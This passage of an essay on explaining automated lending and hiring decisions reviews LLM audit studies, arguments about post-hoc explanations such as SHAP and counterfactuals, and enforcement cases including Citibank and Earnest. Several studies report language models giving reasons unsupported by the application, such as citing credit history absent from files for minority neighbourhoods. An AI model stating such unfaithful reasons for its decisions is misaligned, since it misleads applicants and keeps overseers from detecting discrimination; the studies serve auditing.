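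Another hiring study found effects in the opposite direction. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés and asked four models for a salary estimate and a short rationale. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, three of the four estimated 1.2% to 1.5% more for the man. The same change had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the rationales sounded in only one of 16 comparisons. But the models wrote the rationales in separate requests, to justify a recommendation rather than the salary. The study therefore shows that a reader could not spot the pay gap from the rationales, but it does not prove that the rationales were false.

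### Mortgage refusals and their reason codes

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the American notice duty. It gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused in 2023. One version described the real neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan were the same in both. The models had to approve or deny the loan and, if they denied it, choose from the nine reason codes that lenders use to report refusals to the government.

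The researchers compared the versions in 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. To compare the reasons, they used only applications that the model denied in both versions.

| Model | Average extra denials for the minority neighbourhood | Combinations with significantly more reasons | Combinations with significantly more use of "Other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 14 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
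| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The specific reasons changed with the neighbourhood in ways that the applications cannot explain. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral in 39.7% of denials, compared with 25.4% for the matched white neighbourhoods, although the loan was the same size relative to the property's value. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. An applicant who received that reason would look for an error in her credit report, which played no part in the decision.

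Mistral-7B's results show why checking approval rates alone is not enough. The model denied both versions about equally often, but in the New York comparison for Hispanic neighbourhoods, it gave "Other" as the reason in 51.3% of denials for one version, compared with 7.7% for the other.

The results are limited by the list of codes, because none of the nine stands for the neighbourhood. If a model refused someone because of where the house was, the only code that could cover that reason was "Other", so the vaguest code may sometimes have been the most accurate. The models were also small, had less financial information than an underwriter would, and received their instructions in a format they were not trained on. Agarwal and colleagues note that the missing information may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The size of the gaps is therefore weak evidence of what a bank's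 system would do, but the invented credit problems show that a plausible code can have no basis in the file.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) instead compare the factors in a language model's account of its predictions with the factors SHAP ranks as important. This is a less direct test than changing a fact, because SHAP's rankings can change from one run to the next. A mismatch may come from the model's account, from SHAP or from both.

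### Different justifications for different groups

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tests whether models justify the same decision equally well for everyone. It uses 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law, each in two versions that differ only in a demographic signal such as the name. Five models produced 400 pairs of justifications. All eight measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading difficulty, showed highly significant differences. Paired justifications differed in length by an average of 30 words.

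This evidence is much weaker than it looks. The study tested absolute differences, which ignore which of the two texts was longer. Suppose the woman's justification is ten words longer in half the pairs and the man's is ten words longer in the other half. Neither group is worse off, but the average absolute difference is ten words, which will test as significantly different from zero. Two white men's names could have produced the same result, and the study reports no such comparison.

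The signed differences, which show who got more, are mostly small. Four of the 25 reported comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when about one would be expected by chance. Women received justifications about 17 words longer than men's, and Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct points than Christian applicants, though from only 40 pairs.

The study also cannot show whether the reasons were true. The model received the decision in every prompt and only had to explain it, so it had no factors of its own to reveal or conceal. The study's results matter for a deployer that makes decisions by other means and uses a language model to write the letters.

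### Letters about another system's decision

A language model can describe another system's decision accurately and still mislead. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the SHAP values of a credit model. The letter gives the 48-month loan term as the main reason for the refusal, noting that approved applicants borrowed for about 18 months on average. It scored 100% for the values, directions and ranking of the factors, and it mentions no protected attribute such as sex. A reader could not tell from those scores whether a lower-ranked protected attribute had affected the decision.

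Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often a true reason is useless to the person who receives it. He used seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, so he could calculate every reason for each refusal exactly. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone excluded it. The model Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. A family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

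One study collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and checked whether any change to the facts each explanation cited could reverse the refusal. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave one true reason in full failed this check. For these refusals, the strongest commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and small open models passed 23% to 70% of the time. The strongest commercial models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

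All 14 open models that had started below 90% passed more often when asked for every rule that caused the refusal, with gains of 14 to 61 percentage points. When Arunkumar V withheld the rules from Gemma-4-31B, its pass rate fell from 97% to 58%. A language model is in the same position when it describes a decision by a system it cannot inspect. A lender can therefore greatly improve its letters by giving the model the real grounds and asking for all of them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but baseless reason can persuade people more than the correct one, so applicants are unlikely to notice when a lender skips these steps.

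### Unfaithful reasons that nobody intended

Suppose a lender uses a language model in good faith and sends a woman a refusal that cites collateral, when the deciding factor was her neighbourhood. This is not adversarial compliance, because nobody at the lender chose the stated reason in order to hide anything.

The notice is probably still unlawful if the stated reason was not a real one. Regulation B excuses an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error, but only if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. Even if a model's false reason counts as an electronic error, a lender that never checked the reasons for accuracy could hardly claim the excuse. Shanklin and colleagues note that notices can deter discrimination only if the reasons are faithful, since a creditor could otherwise give an innocuous reason after refusing someone because of a protected characteristic.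 An accidental false reason defeats that purpose too, because it gives the applicant no more cause to complain about discrimination than a lie would.

As with a convenient default setting, that changes once the lender learns of the problem and keeps the system because the letters look harmless. Checking for the problem takes little computing power. Agarwal and colleagues ran their models on a single graphics processor. A lender already has the applications it would need, and could change the neighbourhood or the name, run the model again and compare the results.

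A lender that never runs such a test is harder to judge, because it may not have thought of it or may have trusted its vendor. But its lawyers might search every letter for words such as "race", "sex" and "neighbourhood", send back any that contain them to be rewritten, and never check whether those factors affect the decisions. They would then be selecting letters that conceal any such effect, even if they wrote no false reasons themselves. The lender could not comfortably tell applicants that it does this.

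Instructions against bias also need care. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that neighbourhood demographics must not influence its decision or its reasons, the average gap in denials fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points. But the model also began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, in 10 of 15 combinations. A lender could add that instruction, see the gap shrink and conclude that it had fixed the problem, while more applicants in those neighbourhoods received a reason with no basis in their files.

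## The argument that post-hoc explanations cannot serve opposed parties

If the model is complex, even carefully checked letters would not achieve what the law wants from them, Bordt and colleagues argue. Their 2022 argument concerns post-hoc explanations of single decisions and has four steps:

1. People mostly ask for explanations when their interests conflict with those of the organisation that provides them.
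2. That organisation chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the data that the method uses for comparison.
3. No ground truth singles out one explanation as the correct one, so nobody can show that the organisation should have given another.
4. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a decision or act on it, and both uses require a correct explanation.

If all four hold, an applicant learns at best a few of the factors that contributed to the decision, and at worst wrongly concludes that the decision was objective. The argument does not extend to cooperative settings such as debugging or scientific research, where Bordt and colleagues consider these methods useful.

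### Do lenders and applicants really want different things?

Bordt and colleagues point out that people usually come to trust an expert over many exchanges, in which the expert has something to lose by misleading them. A rejected loan applicant gets one letter, from a lender with little to gain from helping her.

One can object that many lenders want to give correct reasons. An applicant who learns what to improve may come back as a profitable customer, and an American lender risks liability for inaccurate notices.

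But the same lender can have both attitudes at once. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contesting, which aims to reverse a past one. Recourse takes the refusal as correct, and both sides gain if the applicant follows the advice. Contesting starts from the suspicion that the refusal was wrong, and a successful challenge can damage the lender's reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Recourse also depends on facts that the applicant can change, while contesting often depends on facts she can't, such as her gender or age.

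Bob may hope that Alice will earn €40,000 and borrow from him, and still not want her to know about the 20 points for men. So the conflict depends more on the purpose of the explanation than on the lender's character. This narrows the first step of the argument, but the step still holds when the purpose is to contest a decision, which the CJEU has since named as the main purpose of the information about automated decisions.

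### Could the law take the choice away?

The provider controls the method and its settings only as long as the law allows. The interpretation of Regulation B already describes two baselines, and a regulator could also prescribe the method, the settings and the random seed.

The lender would still be free to choose its model, which also shapes the explanations. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show a model was the wrong choice if it predicts as well as the alternatives.

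A lender normally uses one model for everybody, though, and can't swap it to improve a single letter. Prescribing the explanation method, the settings and the seed would therefore stop most case-by-case selection of explanations. But a lender could still build a model whose explanations are convenient for it in every case, just as a convenient baseline kept Alice's college out of every notice.

### The experiments on competing explanations

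The third step has two parts. First, a model uses only the information in its data. If smoking causes a disease but the data record only age and blood pressure, an explanation may include age but never smoking. Second, even within that information, a complex model has no unique true reason for its output. Bordt and colleagues compare the problem to sorting objects into groups without labels, where one can reject absurd groupings but cannot say which of two sensible ones is more correct.

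They support this with small experiments on public datasets and one constructed example.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income, 12 facts per person | Four methods on the same person and model | One version of SHAP gave age a large share, while a DiCE-based method ranked capital gains first |
| German Credit, 20 facts | Counterfactuals for one model | More than 100 for each person |
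| German Credit | The same counterfactuals on two models | Fewer than half of those for a tree-based model worked on a logistic regression |
| Diabetes, 10 facts | Linear regression and random forest, which agreed on 94% of predictions | SHAP explanations differed even where the predictions agreed |
| Breast cancer, 30 facts | Linear regression and random forest with similarly low error | Many counterfactuals changing one fact for the first, none for the second |
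| Breast cancer | The same type of model trained on real and on random labels | SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart |
| Constructed example with two groups | SHAP with one group or everyone as the baseline | Almost the whole attribution moved from one feature to the other |

These examples illustrate that explanations can conflict, but several rest on plots for a handful of people, so they do not show how often. Later work by Brughmans and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues gives better figures on the frequency of conflict.

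The results also support different claims. Two models can agree about a patient for different reasons, in which case correct explanations should differ. The diabetes comparison and the two comparisons between models on German Credit and breast cancer data therefore show what a provider gains by choosing the model, but not that any explanation is arbitrary. The random-label model was right only 36% of the time, against 96% for the properly trained one, yet a reader could not have told from the explanations which had learned anything. However, SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs, not how well it performs. Only the first two rows and the constructed example show one fixed model with many defensible explanations.

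### Accuracy without a unique explanation

A lawyer could accept all of this and reply that no statute requires the one true explanation. The CJEU and Regulation B require the lender to disclose the factors it really used. There are definite answers to whether Bob's model uses gender and whether it would have approved Alice if she were a man. A false reason is still false even if there are many true ones. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner who can query the model can test whether an explanation is consistent with it.

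This reply works well against invented reasons but less well against selected ones. A model with 200 inputs may use all of them a little. To decide which are "principal" or "relevant", the lender has to rank them, and the explanation methods disagree about the ranking.

The law can settle part of the ranking of explanations, though. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom the employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the second fact, even if the extra year is the smaller change by every measure, because race is not an admissible ground. Nobody needs to establish a single reason for his rejection, only that changing an inadmissible fact would have reversed it.

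Testing a model for discrimination requires changing protected attributes together as well as one at a time. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two protected attributes, each having one alternative value, there are three combinations to try, and with five there are 31. These tests also miss discrimination through neutral-looking data such as postcodes. The argument of Bordt and colleagues still holds for ordinary factors, since no statute settles whether income or job tenure mattered more.

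### What an applicant can do with a true counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argues that an explanation need not reveal a model's inner logic. Explanations should instead help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change. In the paper's example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused but would have been accepted with £45,000. She can use that fact even if many other changes would also have worked. Because a counterfactual discloses so little of the model, the authors expected it to reconcile the interests of the two sides.

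This is a good objection when the explanation is meant for recourse. Bob's advice is sound as long as he keeps his model and Alice stays in her job. Bordt and colleagues call post-hoc explanations in adversarial settings "either trivial or harmful", which seems too strong for an explanation like this one.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that counterfactuals, LIME and rule-based explanations can at most show someone contesting a decision that there is an error in either their own case or a similar one. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan but would approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns €100 more. If two such similar people should get the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval.

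They identify three kinds of evidence that could overturn the decision itself:

- **Wrong data.** The lender recorded a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, and the model approves her once the record is correct.
- **Overlooked evidence.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts that the software never saw.
- **Disagreement among equally good models.** The lender's development process could just as well have produced a model that approves her.

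The third kind has a simple bound. Suppose the process could have produced 100 equally well-supported models, of which 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is right given her data, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. An ordinary refusal letter doesn't include this figure, and Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report it.

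Their framework evaluates lenders by the lenders' own standards, such as lending to people who will repay, so it does not cover Alice's complaint. A decision can rest on an accurate prediction and still be illegal. A single counterfactual, if it is the right one, may be enough to start a review for discrimination.

The decision-maker's ability to select the explanation is a reason to let the applicant choose the question. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with the limit protecting the model and other people's data. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to test alternative inputs. An applicant could then ask what would have happened if she were a man.

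She would also have to know what to ask. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of a personality test, and may not have realised that his condition mattered. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving applicants case workers. Bordt and colleagues could answer that such applicants are testing the model rather than receiving an explanation, but I think this dispute is largely about words. Either way, their objection is strongest against explanations that the provider selects.

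### Explanations that reveal nothing about a complex model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), two of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, reach a related conclusion without assuming any conflict between the parties. They ask what a person who receives an explanation of her own case can infer about how the model treats other cases.

Let F be the set of models that she considers possible. Her result rules out every model that would have given her a different one, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation may rule out more, leaving F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other people, and write F|S for all the lists of outputs that the models in F could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

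Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a pattern of results that was possible before. This is a weak requirement, but common methods often fail to meet it.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows it is |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by ordinary search | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
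| Counterfactual that is provably the closest | | A tree of any depth, or a continuous function |

A counterfactual found by an ordinary search shows the model's decision at only one point. If Alice knows that Bob's model adds up points, she can infer that it would also approve a woman with €42,000 and six years in the job. If the model could be any decision tree, it might approve the applicant at exactly €40,000 and refuse her at €40,001. The provably closest counterfactual also shows that the model refuses everyone nearer to the applicant, but practical programs are not guaranteed to find it.

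SHAP fails for a similar reason. Alice's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can give any finite list of other people any scores and still produce the same SHAP values for her. Collecting explanations from many applicants doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

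This strengthens the case against post-hoc explanations. Even if the law prescribed the method and every setting, and an honest lender computed the values exactly, the values could still provide no information about how the model treats anyone else. The problem would then come from the model's complexity rather than the provider's discretion.

The theorem is also less damaging in practice than it sounds. It covers only what the recipient can exclude with certainty, but most people would reasonably think it unlikely that a model approves at €40,000 and refuses at €40,001. Günther and colleagues leave inferences based on probability to future work. However, their positive results guarantee little. For trees of depth 20, the proof needs a sample of about a million people to ensure that the explanation makes a difference.

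The result matters mainly for recourse, where the case for counterfactuals seemed strongest. In their work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe a bank that advises a 32-year-old woman to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year and save it, which takes two years. By then her age and income have also changed, so a complex model might refuse her even with $14,000 in her account. Cards that state the conditions under which the advice holds would help, as would a simpler model.

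Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a necessary condition for a useful explanation, but that seems wrong for discrimination claims. Suppose Alice is refused a loan and told, "As a man with the same record you would have got this loan." This establishes the model's answer for one hypothetical person, which may reveal nothing about any real applicant, but Alice could still take it to a lawyer.

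### Scrutiny of the system instead of the letter

An older line of criticism accepts that explanations may be possible but doubts that they are the right remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) feared that the search for a right to explanation would be a distraction or create a "transparency fallacy". They looked instead to other parts of the GDPR, including data protection impact assessments, certification, privacy by design, and the rights to erase and transfer one's data. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they wrote that meaningful information about a model's logic was more feasible than people thought, but worried that such information would give people the illusion of a remedy.

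Bob's lending shows the appeal of this view. A regulator who saw the gap between his approval rates for men and women would have reason to investigate without reading any letters. Bordt and colleagues likewise recommend that outside examiners test systems directly for discrimination.

Systemic scrutiny has its own gaps. Controllers carry out their own impact assessments, so the conflict of interest remains. A model can also approve men and women at equal rates and still refuse a particular woman whom it would have approved as a man. Somebody also has to prompt the scrutiny, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which now binds every controller in the EU, began with one customer's complaint. Huang and Grote object that replacing individual explanations with institutional oversight gives the people affected no role.

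In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) compare these methods with the legal definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They find the methods useful in many cases but inadequate as the only safeguard for fairness. This position is easier to defend than relying on the methods alone or rejecting them entirely, because an applicant's explanation and a regulator's test can expose different problems.

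### Justifying the decision instead of explaining the model

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* bases its proposal for justification on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A court that relies on an expert must give its own reasons instead of just reporting the expert's decision, and the paper argues that a bank relying on a credit score should do the same. It calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", citing studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret them. It also reports that Berlin's data protection authority already requires deployers to justify automated decisions.

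This avoids the problem of missing ground truth, since people can assess a legal argument without knowing which of a hundred attributions is correct. It also gives the applicant a claim to dispute. If Bob writes that Alice's record does not show sufficient ability to repay, she can reply with evidence that his model never used, such as an unusually low rent.

Justifications leave the provider in control, however, since Bob can omit gender from an argument as easily as from a counterfactual. The paper suggests that language models could eventually draft the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to constrain the models. The justifications would then draw partly on the same post-hoc explanations and present them more persuasively.

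A justification does commit the lender to a standard, which can be tested for consistency. If an income of €30,000 and three years in the job do not qualify Alice for a loan, they should not qualify anyone else in her position. Bob's model nevertheless approves a man with the same record. Alice cannot find him, but an authority with access to Bob's files could.

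## Enforcement cases on missing, generic and false reasons

Authorities in several countries have taken action over bad explanations, sometimes after reading the deployer's internal files and sometimes because of a single complaint. Most European cases concern answers so general that they explained nothing. Most American cases concern wrong reasons, which staff made up or picked because the lender's software did not offer the right ones.

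### Answers that explained nothing

A man with a high regular income and a good score at the credit bureau SCHUFA applied to a German bank for a credit card. The bank's system collected his personal details, income and occupation, combined them with data from outside sources and rejected him without a specific reason. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms and refused to say why it considered him a poor risk. He complained to Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI), which fined the bank €300,000.

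BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, does not name the bank. The entry *Deutsche Kreditbank* in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, identifies it and dates the fine to 31 May 2023.

The authority found that the man could not sensibly contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of an automated decision, almost two years before the CJEU confirmed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In its view, a bank must tell the customer the decisive reasons, including the data and factors it used and the criteria that led to the refusal.

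The bank admitted the violation and accepted the fine. BlnBDI took into account the bank's high turnover and the fact that it had deliberately designed its application and information process this way. But the deliberate design doesn't prove that the bank wanted to hide something in particular, and BlnBDI did not report any factor that the bank was trying to conceal.

Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, fined a company €492,000 after an automated system rejected online credit card applications from several customers with good credit and the company's answers were too general for them to understand why. The authority announced the fine in *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, a statement of 30 September 2025 that did not name the company. The fine made up almost two-thirds of the €775,000 that the authority had imposed under the GDPR that year. It would have been considerably higher if the company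 had not cooperated, and the company accepted it.

According to HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, a company must explain its criteria when it collects the data. If an applicant asks, the company must also tell her which factors were decisive in her case. The company and HmbBfDI worked out new wording for refusals, meant to let applicants understand the decision while protecting the company's legitimate secrets.

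Agreeing on the wording was sensible but addresses only part of the problem. An authority can tell from a letter whether an applicant will understand it, but to tell whether the letter leaves out a decisive factor, the authority also has to know how the model used the applicant's data. The annual report does not mention a test of the model.

The datenschutz notizen blog post *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a related case that Austria's data protection authority decided in September 2025. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, received a confirmation and was rejected about a minute later. The privacy group noyb initiated the complaint. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection, which relied on a score from the credit bureau KSV1870.

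Following *SCHUFA*, the authority treated the bureau's score as an automated decision in its own right, because the score had been decisive for the supplier. It found that both companies had breached their transparency duties. It reprimanded the supplier for saying too little about its use of automated decisions and their logic, and barred the bureau, KSV1870, from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without consent.

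### The Uber and Ola rulings

A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam instead of complaining to a regulator. They wanted to know how the companies' systems matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the cases, Uber had also deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income.

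The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023 and granted most of the requests but rejected one driver's. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the companies had to disclose the factors behind their decisions and the weight of each at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for the drivers to understand the reasons for a decision.

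The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, because the companies could have given partial information.

The companies did better on one point, because the court limited the right to solely automated decisions, relying partly on the English and French versions of the GDPR. Metikoš thinks those versions can also support a broader reading, and points out that the Austrian authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

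Uber argued that its decisions were not solely automated, because employees had reviewed the fraud findings before it deactivated the accounts. The court found that these reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act", as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports, and treated the decisions as solely automated. The lower court had accepted Uber's argument.

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the earlier ruling for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, but had sufficiently explained its decision about a third, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports a penalty of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

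Uber owed this money to the drivers, although news reports called it a fine. The amount for two people was nearly double what the Berlin bank paid the state. It also grew daily, so delay cost Uber more than it would have under a one-off fine. The ruling is also unusual because the court judged explanations that Uber had already given, and accepted one of them.

### Reasons that Citibank's staff made up

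In the Citibank case, employees of the bank's retail card unit reviewed these applications by hand. The decisions were therefore not automated, but the American duty to give reasons covers human refusals too.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) found that from 2015 to 2021 the staff scrutinized applicants more closely if their surnames ended in -ian or -yan, especially if they lived in or near Glendale, California, and often refused them. They took these applicants to be Armenian and suspected them of planning to run up debts and disappear. Employees who failed to spot and refuse such applications risked a lower performance rating, less pay or the loss of authority to approve cards.

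To document the refusals, employees needed reasons that did not mention Armenians. In 2016 an employee who had refused someone for "possible credit abuse/YAN" asked a colleague, "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several apparently pretextual ones, and one second later the first employee replied that the application had been "declined due to possible credit abuse". In 2018 another employee emailed a manager for advice on documenting refusals, because the bank could not tell customers it had refused them for living in Glendale.

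Supervisors and trainers had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. Some did anyway, which gave the CFPB direct evidence that staff had invented reasons. The CFPB also had regressions on seven years of manually reviewed applications, which showed that the bank refused people with these surnames significantly more often than similar applicants.

The regressions support the finding of discrimination but can't show what the bank told any particular applicant. The messages show how staff came up with false reasons, but only in a few instances. Without the messages, the CFPB would still have had a strong discrimination case, but its case about the notices would have been weaker. The findings do not state what started the investigation.

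Citibank consented to the order, which the CFPB announced in November 2023, without admitting or denying the findings. It had to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to affected customers. The penalty covered both the discrimination and the false notices, so the amount due to the notices alone cannot be determined. The order also required the bank to monitor staff communications and to analyse its credit decisions for discrimination at least once a year.

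The CFPB ended the order on 16 October 2025, less than two years after issuing it. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends consent order against Citibank over Armenian discrimination allegations* (2025), the agency determined that the bank had paid the penalty and redress and had taken steps to prevent new violations. It also waived any claims that the bank had breached the order. Citibank is still bound by ECOA, but it no longer has to give the CFPB the yearly analysis, which was the part of the order most likely to reveal further violations.

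A Citi spokesperson later said that a few employees had taken "impermissible actions" while trying to stop a fraud ring, and apologised to applicants they had treated unfairly. That account is hard to reconcile with the finding that supervisors and trainers gave the instructions. The case never went to trial, so no court has decided which account is right.

### Reasons missing from a drop-down menu

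Earnest, which mainly makes and refinances private student loans, paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Attorney General, whose office had investigated the company's underwriting and targeted advertising. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations.

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model included a subscore based on the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, the same kind of factor as in Alice's American example. According to the Attorney General, this subscore made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose points.

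When employees refused someone by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Several versions of the menu lacked some of the educational factors that the models used, such as the college's default rate, its rank or the type of degree. If the real reason was not on the menu, the employee picked another one.

Earnest also used a model to write the reasons, and it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, with no insight into how that model had reached its result.

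The Attorney General alleged that picking substitutes from the menu led to inaccurate reasons "in some instances". In others, the substitute may well have been true. If an applicant lost points for both her low income and her college's default rate, and the menu listed only low income, her notice would have given one real reason and left out the other, much like Bob's letter to Alice.

The Attorney General alleged that many reasons were missing from Earnest's menu at various times, which looks more like neglect than a plan to keep colleges out of the notices. The office did not need to prove a plan, since it alleged only that Earnest knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court tested them.

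The $2.5 million settlement covered more than the notices, so the total does not show how much was for the notices alone. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) also lists arbitrary decisions by underwriters, the effect of the college default rate on Black and Hispanic applicants, and a rule that automatically refused people because of their immigration status.

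The conditions are more demanding than those in the European cases. Earnest must use interpretable models for lending decisions and be able to validate every reason in every notice. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how it used the prediction. It may no longer use college default rates or school rankings in its models, and it must report on its compliance to the state for several years.

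With these records, an investigator could check whether the reasons in an old notice had lowered the applicant's score and whether the notice omitted a larger factor. But the list of required records does not include any other explanations that Earnest generated for the same applicant and decided not to send.

### Auto lenders that had not tested their reasons

The CFPB found a less advanced version of the problem at auto lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a January report on the agency's examinations, criticised how these lenders chose the reasons to put in notices when a refusal depended on a model's score. The lenders had never validated that their method gave accurate results.

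The examiners told the lenders to test and validate the methods they used to identify principal reasons, but did not report that any particular notice was false. The lenders changed their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing. The published account does not name the lenders or mention a penalty. The CFPB refers to institutions in the plural to protect their identity, so the account may describe a single lender.

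These findings matter more than their mild outcome suggests because the examiners looked at how lenders selected reasons as well as the reasons themselves.

Even so, the examiners asked whether the method was accurate, and both of Alice's American notices would have passed that test. The report based the duty to validate post-hoc explanations on one of the circulars that the CFPB withdrew four months later.

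### True but selected explanations

No authority in these cases accepted an explanation as true but objected that the deployer had chosen it to hide something. Earnest's menu comes closest, because some of the notices may have been true but incomplete, though the Attorney General alleged inaccuracy rather than selective disclosure of true reasons. The Amsterdam judges considered whether Uber had told drivers enough, but that dispute was about missing information.

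Asking whether the evidence in each of these cases would also have exposed Bob helps show why a case like his might never reach an authority.

| Case | What revealed the fault | Would this have exposed Bob? |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin and Hamburg | Applicants with good credit received answers that did not fit their case | No, because his letter gives Alice specific and plausible reasons |
| Uber and Ola | Drivers sued for the factors and their weights | Yes, if Alice sued for the same information |
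| Citibank | Staff messages and a statistical analysis of refusals | The analysis would show the gap between men and women, and messages might show why he chose the letter |
| Earnest | The state investigated the models and the menu of reasons | Yes, if it noticed that gender is an input but never a stated reason |
| Auto lenders | Examiners reviewed how lenders selected reasons | Perhaps, if Bob's method for selecting reasons excludes gender |

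The table suggests that complaints are a poor way to find selected explanations. The Berlin customer knew that his credit was good and could see that the bank's answer explained nothing. If the bank had named a true reason, such as the number of cards he already had, he might have cancelled one and applied again instead of complaining, and the authority would not have learned of the case. Complaints therefore lead authorities to missing reasons much more readily than to misleading ones, so the lack of cases doesn't show whether selected explanations are rare or common.

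Pooling requests could help somewhat. According to datenschutz notizen, noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people concerning the credit bureau CRIF and criticised the bureau's explanations of its scoring as often cursory. The same approach might reveal a gap that no single letter shows, but a group would need many applicants to the same lender and some idea of what the letters should say.

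It's also possible that deployers rarely select explanations this carefully. In Europe they often had no need to, because a vague answer was easier and, until the CJEU's ruling in 2025, they could argue that the GDPR required nothing more. The German fines make vague answers more expensive. But a company that has to give specific reasons can choose which ones to give, so selected explanations could become more common as authorities succeed against generic ones. Nothing in the Hamburg case suggests that the company there is selecting its explanations this way.

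This argument is weaker for the United States, where lenders have had to give specific reasons since the 1970s. The Citibank messages show that some people with something to hide will invent a reason. An employee could often have found a real weakness in the application almost as quickly. If that weakness had also contributed to the refusal, the notice would have been true but incomplete, and much harder to challenge.

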